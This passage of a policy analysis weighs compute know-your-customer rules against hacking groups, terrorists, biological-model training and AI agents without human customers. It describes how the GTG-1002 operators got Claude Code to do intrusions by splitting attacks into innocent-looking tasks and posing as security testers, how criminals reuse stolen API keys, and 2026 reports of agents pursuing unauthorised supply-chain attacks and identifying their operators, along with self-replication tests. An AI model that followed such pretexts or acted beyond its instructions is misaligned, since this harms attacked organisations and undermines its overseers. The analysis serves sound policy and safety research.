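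Operators would probably wrongly refuse some kinds of customers more often than others. The remote-access rule's ownership checks could make them wary of customers with even a small Chinese shareholder. A cautious operator might turn away a Canadian start-up that is 15 percent owned by a Chinese investor, since a small customer is worth less to it than the next shipment of chips. Banks sometimes do the same to charities that work in war zones, a practice known as de-risking.

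### The cost of the 2024 proposal

Evidence about the cost of general identity checks in the United States comes mainly from the companies that would have had to run them. The Bureau of Industry and Security received 21 comments on its initial plans in 2021. Most commenters wanted the bureau to weigh costs against benefits and expected "substantial" compliance costs, but the bureau's summary gives no dollar figures.

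Commenters warned about lost foreign business and asked for rules consistent with European and Californian data protection law. They still generally supported verifying all prospective customers, and some opposed any exemptions.

American customers would have faced at least one extra question too, because a provider has to find out who is foreign.

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, because a provider needs a written program, software and trained staff however many customers it has. If a small provider spends $300,000 a year on compliance for 1,000 customers and a large one spends $30 million for 5 million, the small provider pays $300 per customer and the large one pays $6. The Bureau's proposed exemption for providers with good programs against abuse might not remove this difference, because a provider would have to describe its program in a written submission, and a large company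 is more likely to have both the program and the lawyers to describe it.

### Malaysian data centers and their other customers

The remote-access rule's burden on lawful customers is most visible in Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. By November 2026, 55 of its 117 approved data center projects were operating.

The rule favours American cloud companies there, because it exempts them from the license that local operators need for new advanced chips. The monthly reports required for this exemption must include quantities and processing performance, according to The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the current five after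 consulting other officials.

Analysts at the Malaysian investment bank Kenanga expect data center demand to favour US-based customers and operators without links to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Kenanga and another bank, RHB, expect little harm, but they were assessing construction companies, many of whose clients are American. A Malaysian start-up could lose more if American cloud providers become its only source of new chips. Buying its own chips may not be easy, because the license requirement depends on their destination. Holland & Knight note that the rule also removes the exception for low processing performance that came with the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule.

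Customers without Chinese owners can expect more questions too. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that firms whose transactions involve customers from non-US countries could face more extensive due diligence and KYC checks by the US authorities, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Providers may also have to ask about their customers' business, so a Korean start-up that supplies a translation model to a factory in Shenzhen might have to disclose that contract to rent chips in Johor.

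Confidentiality agreements prevent most operators from sharing such information, according to Royce Tan of MBSB Research, quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Colocation operators, which provide the physical infrastructure, may not know who ultimately uses the computing capacity. These operators may have to choose between asking customers to give up some confidentiality and raising a red flag with their chip supplier.

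Malaysia plans its own disclosure law, and its trade ministry is already gathering customer information. Johari says the disclosure duty will cover only chips subject to US export controls. Tan wants a secure channel for the authorities to identify affected facilities without exposing commercial secrets. The bill is due in parliament in 2027, while operators with large Chinese customers need American licenses by February.

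Operators may also have to change how they share chips. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping compute for companies from embargoed countries separate from compute for everyone else. Suppose each group's demand varies between 700 and 1,100 chips, and one group's demand always peaks when the other's is lowest. A shared pool would need 1,800 chips, but separate pools would need 2,200 in total, or 22 percent more. Customers in both groups could pay for the idle chips.

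Some lawful customers might gain, however. If Chinese companies have to leave data centers in Johor, the operators will want new tenants, and a Malaysian laboratory could get a better price. This would help most before the license requirement starts to limit new supply.

The clearest risk for an honest customer is that governments restrict its provider. On 24 November the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. Malaysia then had its investment agency tell data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve them, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Any customers of these companies might have to move their work, even if they had passed every check.

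### A dangerous project under a real name

A small biotechnology company in Boston might want to train the smaller version of Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. Its founders believe the model would help them design vaccines, and it might, but it might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. By the earlier estimate, the training could cost as little as $90. The company would pass an identity check because it gives its real name and pays with a valid card.

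Only information about the workload could reveal the problem, and what a provider can easily collect isn't enough. The provider might recognise a short training run and measure its size, but Heim and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot currently verify what kind of data a customer trains on without direct access to the customer's code and data. To the provider, the virus project could look like a hospital fine-tuning a model on medical notes.

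Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing everything else. For instance, a company might prove that its training data contained no sequences from a list of dangerous viruses. This would still require a rule obliging the company to provide the proof, and a way to handle models trained on its own hardware.

A reporting threshold can at least depend on the type of model. Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the general one, for developers of models trained mainly on biological sequences. The full Evo 2 used about 22 times as much compute as this biological threshold. The Boston company's project would use about 1/2,500 of the biological threshold, so even this stricter rule would not have covered it.

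Checking the name still has some value, because investigators could find the company quickly if something went wrong. Knowing this might make a careless founder more careful, but it would do less to deter someone who believed the work was safe.

### The case for exempting small users

The strongest civil-liberties objection to compute KYC concerns people who rent only a little computing power. A record of everyone who rents a chip would include journalists analysing leaked documents and dissidents running a private translation model, and a government could later use it for purposes unrelated to AI. Honest customers could avoid being in the record only by buying their own hardware or giving up the work.

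Heim and colleagues compare compute providers with other companies that governments require to keep records, including communications companies that must retain customer data. That precedent also supports the objection, because in 2014 the EU's highest court struck down the bloc's data retention directive, partly because it covered practically everyone, including people with no link to serious crime. A compute rule covering only very large customers would be easier to defend on these grounds.

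Heim and colleagues favour such a narrow focus. They expect little effect on competition because their measures target large providers and customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. But exempting small users only partly answers the competition objection. A start-up that grows large enough to challenge Google would face checks when it rents chips, while Google DeepMind could avoid them by using its parent company's chips, unless the law also covered internal use.

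The remote-access rule has no such exemption, since its customer checks apply even below the license threshold. BIS could relax these checks and keep the threshold. Suppose a data center has 10,000 H100s and knows that customers without embargoed-country links use 9,300 of them. The remaining 700 chips are below the threshold even if Chinese companies rent all of them. If BIS relaxed the checks, the data center could rent eight chips each to 87 customers without asking about the customers' owners, provided its linked sites did not push the total over the threshold.

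An exemption would make some small customers harder to trace after a crime, so its merits depend on the rule's purpose. If the aim is to stop excluded companies from doing large training runs, identifying someone who spends $90 helps very little. The Boston company would have passed the check.

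## Hacking groups, state-backed and criminal

An exemption for small customers in compute know-your-customer rules would cover most hackers. To break into a company's network, a hacking group needs an internet connection, a few servers and, increasingly, an AI model to do the tedious parts. State-backed and criminal groups have different aims, but they get these resources in much the same ways, and few of them need to rent an AI chip.

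### Where hackers get computing power

Hackers have long rented ordinary servers for days or weeks at a time to look for weak spots in other people's systems, send phishing emails, control malware and store stolen files. These servers contain no AI chips, so the remote-access rule doesn't cover them, but the identity checks under Executive Order 13984 would.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a French-speaking criminal who used only ten servers in Amazon's cloud to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left inside. Anthropic doesn't say whether the criminal rented the servers or used someone else's stolen account. A sign-up check would have missed a stolen account.

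Hackers can also hide behind devices that no compute provider runs. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), the Chinese group APT27 used Google's Gemini model to help write software that probably manages a relay network. The software passes traffic through three devices in a row, apparently including mobile routers, so an attack looks like it comes from somebody's home.

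To use AI, a hacking group can open an account for a hosted model under a false name or steal an API key, the code a customer's software sends with each request to identify the account to charge. A compute provider's identity check wouldn't catch either, because the provider checks the AI company that rents its chips, not the people who use that company's models. Amazon and Google, for example, own most of the chips behind Claude, and their customer is Anthropic, which would pass the check because it gives its real identity.

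Hackers who use open-weight models also give compute providers little to check. They can run a small model on a gaming card at home, without a provider. To run a larger one, they can rent an H100 for a weekend for about $150. The provider could identify that customer, but could hardly afford to investigate them for such a small sale.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes the best-documented espionage case. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and named the group behind it GTG-1002, short for "Generative Threat Group". It judged the group to be Chinese and state-sponsored, but the report does not give the evidence for this.

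The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing clients' defences.

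Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it. A human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its claims. Most of the hacking tools were ordinary open-source ones.

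The group's sustained activity eventually exposed it. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banned accounts as it found them and warned the victims it had identified. It has not said what names or payment methods the accounts used, so outsiders cannot tell whether a stricter sign-up check would have caught them.

### Why a state with chips would use someone else's model

An operation like this doesn't need many chips. If GTG-1002 ran 100 agents at once, it would have needed 2 to 20 H100s, at the ratio assumed earlier of 5 to 50 agents per chip. Even 20 is less than 3 percent of the remote-access threshold, and one blacklisted Chinese university recently rented 16 H200s at an ordinary price. A shortage of chips therefore cannot explain why a group working for the Chinese state would send its attacks through an American company that could read them.

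The group probably wanted access to Claude rather than computing power. Anthropic does not let anyone download Claude, so the group could not have run it on chips in Shanghai. It could have run open-weight models there, but the best of those are about half a year behind in cyber capabilities.

Other Chinese groups have worked to get access to American models. Google Threat Intelligence Group found one that pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models behind a single relay. Another tried to use a script that registers premium accounts, gets past the text-message check and cancels the subscriptions immediately. Government offices use American models too. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a religious affairs intelligence office in China replaced many teams of analysts with a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands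 of investigations a month. All these users could have chosen DeepSeek or Qwen, which no American company could ban them from using.

Another possible explanation, besides scarcity of the model, is that the people who do a state's hacking have no access to the state's chips. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an espionage group in Changsha, GTG-10007, that included two undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. People like this can open an account much more easily than they can get a government server.

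Hackers may use a hosted model for convenience even when they could download it for free and run it themselves. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported on malware called LAMEHUG, which it linked with moderate confidence to the Russian state group APT28. The malware sent requests to an open-weight Qwen model through the American company Hugging Face. That model has 32 billion parameters, so the group could have run it on a good gaming graphics card.

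A check on chip rentals would have made no difference to these groups. Only the company that hosts the model can refuse them, and a refused group can switch to an open-weight model, losing perhaps half a year of progress and some convenience.

Some state users already use Chinese models, or think they do. Anthropic describes a user, probably affiliated with the Chinese army, who asked Moonshot's Kimi to analyse footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Moonshot secretly forwarded this request to Claude through false accounts, as it did with other customers' requests. Even if Moonshot had fully verified its customer's identity, Anthropic would have seen only Moonshot's false accounts.

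### Criminals on other people's accounts

Criminals have taken up the same methods. In August 2025 Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) reported a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who was selling ransomware written by AI. People still directed the extortion closely. The 2026 edition describes operations in which AI agents did much more by themselves:

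| Group | Who Anthropic thinks it is | Scale | Access to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations targeted | Not stated |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking operators in Changsha | About 50 targeted | Accounts, since banned |
| GTG-50014 | Affiliates of the extortion collective ShinyHunters | Data of about 200 companies taken through one supplier | Accounts, since banned, and a stolen key |
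| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies attacked in four days | Its own keys, then victims' keys |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political hacker | 42 targets, at least 14 entered | Stolen keys only |

A stolen API key gives a hacker free use of the model and makes the activity look like the owner's. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks, partly to attack a French retail chain. GTG-50029 used only stolen keys for a month. Its software searched public files for keys, tested them and rotated among them so that its requests blended in with the real owners' requests. GTG-50020 switched to a victim's keys automatically whenever it obtained some.

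In the cost formula used earlier, S for such a hacker is only the effort of finding a key, because the victim pays the bill. S is therefore far below R, the price of renting chips, so KYC for chip rentals adds nothing to the hacker's costs.

Criminals also sell stolen access to AI models. In a lawsuit announced in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of using stolen keys to enter its Azure OpenAI service and reselling the access. The supply of stolen keys may be growing. Google reports that in March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed to have planted password-stealing code in several popular software packages. One was LiteLLM, which companies use to connect their software to various AI models, so compromising it could expose many companies' keys.

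Some criminals have also learned to beat identity checks directly. GTG-50020 ran what Anthropic calls a "fraud account factory", which automated sign-ups on exchanges and marketplaces, including the identity verification, and stored the approved accounts for later use. In another scheme, the group sent victims to a copy of a verification page that relayed everything to the real one. The victims passed the real check with genuine documents, and the group captured the approved sessions.

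These schemes did not target compute providers. But the same trick could fool a provider that checks customers through a similar web page, and its records would then contain the victim's name.

### Chatbots sold to criminals

Criminal forums advertise AI models without safeguards, but the sellers do not necessarily train models or run data centers. The sellers of one of these products, Xanthorox, advertised it as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for producing malware and phishing campaigns. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, connected by open-source software. Google disabled the accounts it had identified.

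Google concludes that hackers struggle to develop their own models and rely on mature ones. This gives less reason to look for criminals among the customers who rent chips for training. It also means that a model's developer can sometimes shut down a criminal product that appears independent, at least until the seller finds new accounts.

Buyers of resold access may not get the model they pay for. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

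### What a model's developer can check

A developer sees what its customers ask for, which a compute provider normally doesn't, so it can catch someone who has passed the identity checks. But if a new account costs a few dollars, a banned group can return the same day, so detection works much better when identities are expensive to replace.

Suppose Anthropic allowed security testing only for verified companies and took ten days to detect and ban each malicious one. If a convincing front company took 90 days to prepare, a group that wanted uninterrupted access would need nine in preparation at all times. At the invented price of $50,000 per front used earlier, it would spend about $1.8 million a year on 36 fronts. An intelligence agency might pay that, but most criminals would look for a cheaper way in, such as stealing keys from customers Anthropic had already verified. To counter this,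 Anthropic would need to notice when an account started behaving differently, or let customers restrict what each key can do.

Developers can also withhold their most capable models from most customers. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, whose safeguards greatly limit harmful hacking. It also says GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. These are Anthropic's statements about its own security, and they cover only what it detected.

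Strict safeguards on one model may lead users to switch to another. When the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyber skills, the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees switched to an older Claude model and a rival American company's best model because they considered the safeguards on those models weaker. A hacking group could do the same, so its S depends partly on the least careful developer with a good enough model.

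### What threat reports miss

Most of the cases above come from companies describing misuse they caught on their own services. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3 percent of the account holders had used AI to write malware and 6.5 percent to move around inside a network they had entered. These figures cover only the hackers Anthropic identified, and better-hidden ones may work differently. Mishcon de Reya points out that skilled groups may choose open-source models to avoid being watched.

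The shortage of reports about hackers running their own models is weak evidence that few do, because this use may be harder to detect. Suppose 500 groups use hosted models and developers detect half of them, while another 500 run open-weight models themselves and investigators detect 2 percent. The published record would then contain 250 hosted cases and 10 open-weight ones.

In its May edition, Google described an attack program that criminals had planned to use on a large scale. The program bypassed the second login step in a popular administration tool by using a flaw unknown to the tool's makers. Google was highly confident that the criminals had used an AI model, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It did not think the model was Gemini. The criminals might have used another company's model, a stolen account or a model run on a personal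 computer.

### Whether closing criminal hosts squeezes their customers

Criminal hackers depend heavily on rented servers because they need machines that stay online to control malware and publish stolen data, and few gangs have their own data centers. A small number of "bulletproof" hosts serve many of these gangs, so governments could try to constrain the gangs by acting against the hosts.

The European Union tried this with Stark Industries, a British-registered host whose servers had supported Russian state hackers and criminals. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* traces most of what happened next, and the final entry comes from Krebs on Security (2026):

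| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10–13 April 2025 | Stark starts moving its Russian internet addresses to a new Moscow company |
| 8 May | The press reports that sanctions are coming |
| 13 May | A new entity for Stark's Moldovan parent appears in the internet address registry |
| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark and the two brothers who founded it |
| 29 May | The parent rebrands as THE.Hosting, under a Dutch company called WorkTitans |
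| 24 June | WorkTitans has its own network |
| 18 May 2026 | Dutch investigators arrest two suspects and seize more than 800 servers |

Recorded Future calls the sanctions "largely ineffective" and found that they caused no significant or lasting disruption. The EU named the parent company in its reasons for the sanctions but did not sanction it, which made the transfer easier.

There is no public measurement of how quickly the customers moved. Many may not have had to, because the host changed its name and kept its IP addresses. Recorded Future still saw GrayAlpha, a group that overlaps with the criminal gang FIN7, using Stark's servers in mid-2025. *Sanctioned, seized, still scanning*, by the security company ELLIO, reports that Danish authorities linked the infrastructure to attacks on government bodies during the municipal elections that November, and that the network continued scanning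 even after the Dutch seizure.

Hosting companies have evaded American sanctions in similar ways. The United States sanctioned the Russian host Aeza in July 2025, and Aeza rebranded and built new infrastructure, according to Cybersecurity Help's *The US and partners sanction Russian bulletproof hosting firms linked to ransomware*. In November the United States and Britain sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that they described as a front for Aeza. The same month, Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025) reported that the United States, Britain and Australia had jointly sanctioned another Russian host, Media Land. On the day of the announcement, an official quoted in the National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025) predicted that the sanctions would make it harder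 for criminals to plan, launch and profit from their schemes.

A KYC duty would not have improved these hosts' behaviour. The Record reports that American officials allege one Media Land employee collected customers' payments and coordinated services with cybercriminals, so the company presumably knew who its customers were.

A check further up the supply chain looks more promising. WorkTitans presented itself as a recruitment firm, and a supplier that asked why such a firm needed a hosting network might have become suspicious. But Dutch investigators allege that a second company, controlled by the other suspect, helped the scheme by connecting the servers to the internet, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Requiring suppliers to check their customers does little when the supplier is part of the scheme, unless an authority also inspects the supplier.

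Unlike the sanctions, however, the Dutch police action removed servers, so the host could not transfer them. If each such raid stops a gang for five days, the gang would lose 1.4 percent of its working time with one raid a year and 16 percent with one a month. Monthly raids would also force it to keep paying for replacement servers. Even then, a profitable gang could afford to keep operating. GTG-50020 demanded $1.5 to 2.5 million for the data from one intrusion. If one victim in twenty paid the lower amount, each attempt would bring in $75,000 on average, enough for many cheap servers and false identities.

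A gang that wanted 200 H100s for a month would be easier to constrain, since few hosts have that many and the bill would be over $400,000. The gangs in these reports didn't need that hardware, because a stolen key let them use a better model at someone else's expense.

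## Terrorist groups, lone individuals and AI agents without a human customer

Know-your-customer rules do little to constrain terrorist groups and people acting alone. These actors own few or no data-center chips and would have to rent if they needed much compute, but they need very little. It is harder to say how much the rules constrain an AI agent acting without a human customer, which owns nothing and would also have to rent any large amount of compute.

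### What terrorists use AI for

Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026) reports that terrorists and violent extremists in the European Union used image, audio and video generators in 2025 to make propaganda such as deepfakes and memes. They also used chatbots to recruit people and AI applications to do preliminary research on attacks. Much of the generated material was hateful but legal, because developers train most AI tools to refuse illegal requests. Some users shared ways to get around the refusals. eucrim's *Europol TE-SAT 2025*, a summary of the previous edition, also lists propaganda and hate speech among the uses of generative AI in 2024.

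United Nations experts who monitor al-Qaida and Islamic State came to a similar view. In their report, attached to the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026), they write that the groups have become more proficient with AI, "primarily in propaganda", but describe no "step change in capability". Both groups have appealed to cyber experts to join them, which suggests they lack skilled people. The United Nations reports that speakers at a Security Council meeting on Islamic State named advanced AI, along with cryptocurrencies and drones, as a growing concern.

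These uses take very little computing power. A hosted service or a gaming card at home can make a meme or translate a speech. The most demanding use is probably a chatbot that talks to many potential recruits at once. A group could run such a chatbot for about $2,200 a month if the model fit on one H100 and the chip matched DeepSeek's rate of about 50 simultaneous answers.

Most terrorist attacks require no AI. EU countries reported 45 completed, failed or foiled attacks in 2025, including 15 stabbings, 11 bombings and seven arson attacks. Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with a blade. Europol warns that modern technology makes sophisticated attacks easier even for small cells, so past attacks are only a rough guide to future ones.

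In September 2025, two young men in Belgium who were linked to Islamic State's ideology tried to make explosives to attack a public figure. Their internet searches exposed them. A search engine or chatbot company can see such queries, but a compute provider normally cannot. The provider could check the customer's name against a sanctions list, but a new recruit is unlikely to be on one.

### The compute needed for help with a biological weapon

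Of the ways terrorists could use AI, people most fear help with a biological weapon. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that biosecurity experts originally divided this risk between language models, which could give novices access to dangerous knowledge, and biological models, which could help experts design more dangerous pathogens. Righetti and colleagues argue that coding agents blur this division because they can help people without biological training use and modify biological models.

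They tried this in March 2026. One of them, an AI engineer with no background in biology, spent a weekend and about $760 using a coding agent to train Evo 2 further on virus data that its developers had deliberately left out. The model got better at predicting the sequences it had trained on, but its improvement on other viruses was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues consider the risk from the modified model low, partly because better public models already exist.

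They also estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 on today's hardware. The table compares these projects with the remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million TPP and the revoked Order 14110's threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models.

| Project | Rental cost | Chips | Share of 12 million TPP | Share of 10^23 FLOP |
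|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt Evo 2, as in March 2026 | $760 | 5 H100s for a weekend | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Run a very large open-weight model for 100 hours | $2,300 | 4 B200s | 1.2% | No training |
| Train a model like AlphaFold 2 | $50,000 | 8 H100s for 90 days | 1.1% | 24% |
| Train a model like Evo 2 | $4.7 million | 730 H100s for 90 days | 96% | 2,200% |

The compute figures for adapting Evo 2 and training AlphaFold 2 assume that all the money went to renting H100s at $3 an hour. This overstates the compute for Evo 2, because the $760 also paid for the coding agent.

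Only training a model like Evo 2 from scratch comes close to the license threshold. Repeating the AlphaFold 2 project would take more than 758 H100s only if it were finished in less than a day. The license requirement would not apply to a terrorist group from Belgium or Ohio, however many chips it used.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

A design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with the practical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI,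 without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better on some partial measures. In the cell culture task, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

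The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the whole sequence. Its planners had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Everyone in the trial had about the same computing equipment, so it tested the effect of compute only indirectly. The participants used little compute. They worked on Chromebooks, and the most any of them used in eight weeks was 1.4 million tokens. A single chip could produce that many in about 22 minutes at the rate DeepSeek reported for its own service. Participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

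The models often gave the participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, and text is a poor way to learn physical technique. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A real attacker would also have to find a laboratory and materials, which the organisers supplied.

Other studies suggest that AI can help more. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that non-experts using the best models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using only the internet. Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, but Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that novices in AISI's internal studies also succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help. Models have since improved. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA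 assembly tasks*, leading models consistently matched or beat PhD biologists on well-documented technical procedures, but had mixed results on tasks that needed creativity.

If these studies are a better guide than the trial, biological misuse is a greater danger than the trial indicated, but compute KYC is no more useful against it. RAND also identifies expertise as the barrier that AI agents may lower. To get that expertise from AI, an attacker would need only an account for a hosted model or, at most, a few chips to run an open-weight one.

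### A group that trains its own model

Compute KYC would be most useful against a terrorist group that cannot find what it needs in any public model. Such a group might want a biological model specialised for a harmful purpose, and it would have to rent chips to train one. Coding agents could make such a project more likely by doing much of the engineering. Three graduate students at MIT built Boltz-1, an open-source model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months.

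Whether a provider would notice such a customer depends largely on the size of the bill. If the provider spends 1 percent of the bill on checks, it can spend about $8 on someone adapting Evo 2, which might cover an automated check of a name and a payment card. It can spend about $500 on someone training a model like AlphaFold 2, enough for an employee to spend a few hours finding out whether the customer's laboratory exists. For someone training a model like Evo 2, it can spend about $47,000, enough for a thorough investigation.

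A careful provider would therefore probably start to notice implausible customers when their bills reached tens of thousands of dollars, and would rarely miss one with a bill of several million. A patient group could stay at the lower end of that range by renting one eight-chip server for three months at about $17,000 a month.

Some terrorist groups have enough money to train a biological model. The UN experts cite reports that JNIM, an al-Qaida affiliate in West Africa, received a single ransom of around $50 million, more than ten times the cost of training a model like Evo 2. JNIM would still have to turn the ransom into payments that a cloud company accepts and find people who can train one. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, scientists and legal businesses, though its attempts at biological attacks failed. A similar group today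 might rent chips through one of its own companies. A check of the company's owners would reveal the link, but this would matter only if someone already considered the group dangerous.

However, such a group may lack data rather than compute. The data used to train AlphaFold 2 took decades and about $12 billion to produce. Righetti and colleagues think data may be the main limit on harmful biological models, but they are unsure, because a model for one narrow purpose might need little data or compute. More chips will not help the group if the data does not exist, and if a small model is enough, the group will rent too little compute to attract attention. KYC therefore matters only when the data is available and the group still needs a large training run.

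Checking the users of biological AI tools looks more useful than checking compute customers. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes grading these tools by risk and verifying that their users are legitimate. This is also a form of KYC, but the company that controls the tool does the checking, and it knows what the tool can do. Wei, Siegel and Henderson point out in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that the proposal comes too late for models that people can already download and modify, such as Evo 2. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models but might not survive fine-tuning.

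Righetti and colleagues also want governments to require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders. An attacker who needs to order DNA would face that check regardless of which model produced the design or who owned the chips.

### What an agent needs to run

An AI agent without a human customer might have escaped its operator's control, or somebody might have started it and then abandoned it. It needs a machine to run on, and if it copies its own model elsewhere, it also needs chips with enough memory. A model the size of Kimi K2.5 would need about four B200s, which cost $17,000 a month in total, while gpt-oss-120b would need one H100, which costs $2,200 a month.

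An AI agent could copy only the software that directs its work, rather than a model, and send requests to a hosted model from a cheap, ordinary server. Rules on renting AI chips would not cover that server, so the company hosting the model would be in a better position to stop the agent.

No country recognises an AI agent as a legal person, and an agent has no passport or date of birth. If a provider must verify every customer's identity, an agent that told the truth would be excluded without a separate prohibition, because it would have no identity to verify. A terrorist who is not on any list can tell the provider the truth and still get the chips, because no rule requires the provider to refuse.

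### Tests of self-replication

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, from spring 2025, tests whether models have the abilities they would need to spread by themselves. Its 20 evaluations cover four abilities: obtaining a model's parameters, obtaining money or compute, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping that copy running. The tests took place in a closed environment and, where possible, used simulated versions of services such as cloud providers and payment processors.

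AISI tested seven leading models. The best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine when given the hardest versions. Models were good at renting suitable machines through cloud providers' websites and making cryptocurrency payments, but they failed completely at a simple identity check. AISI concluded that they would face significant barriers to using the financial system "without human enablers". It expected later models to do substantially better on the identity check because image generation was improving.

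The December 2025 trends report gave newer results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time by summer 2025. The 60 percent figure combines different tasks, so it does not show how often either model passed an identity check. Models were best at obtaining money and compute, and much weaker at installing copies of themselves and keeping control of the machines. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

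These results are more than a year old, and models have become much more capable since then, so the weaknesses AISI found may have shrunk. AISI's blog listed no newer replication results in late November 2026.

### Agents that acted without permission in 2026

In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate itself. The government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* made the broader claim that no model in AISI's tests had shown "harmful or spontaneous behaviour".

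In 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation, according to AISI. In October, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in this incident, meaning an attack that tampers with software or services other organisations rely on. AISI had also reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain activity in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

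In a milder case in April, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of one of its human operators.

AISI reported these events as unauthorised attacks and information gathering, which are quite different from an agent renting its own servers. An agent in an evaluation already has machines that its evaluator provides. If the evaluator rents them, the provider's identity check would correctly identify the customer as a government institute entitled to use the chips. The check could still help after an attack, because someone who traced the attack to the provider could quickly learn whom to call to switch the agent off.

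The incidents make the RepliBench results more worrying because models that might have some of the abilities needed to spread have now also shown signs of acting outside their instructions. In 2025, a sceptic could reasonably say there were no such signs. However, attacking other people's systems during a test is different from trying to escape.

### Whether identity checks would stop an agent

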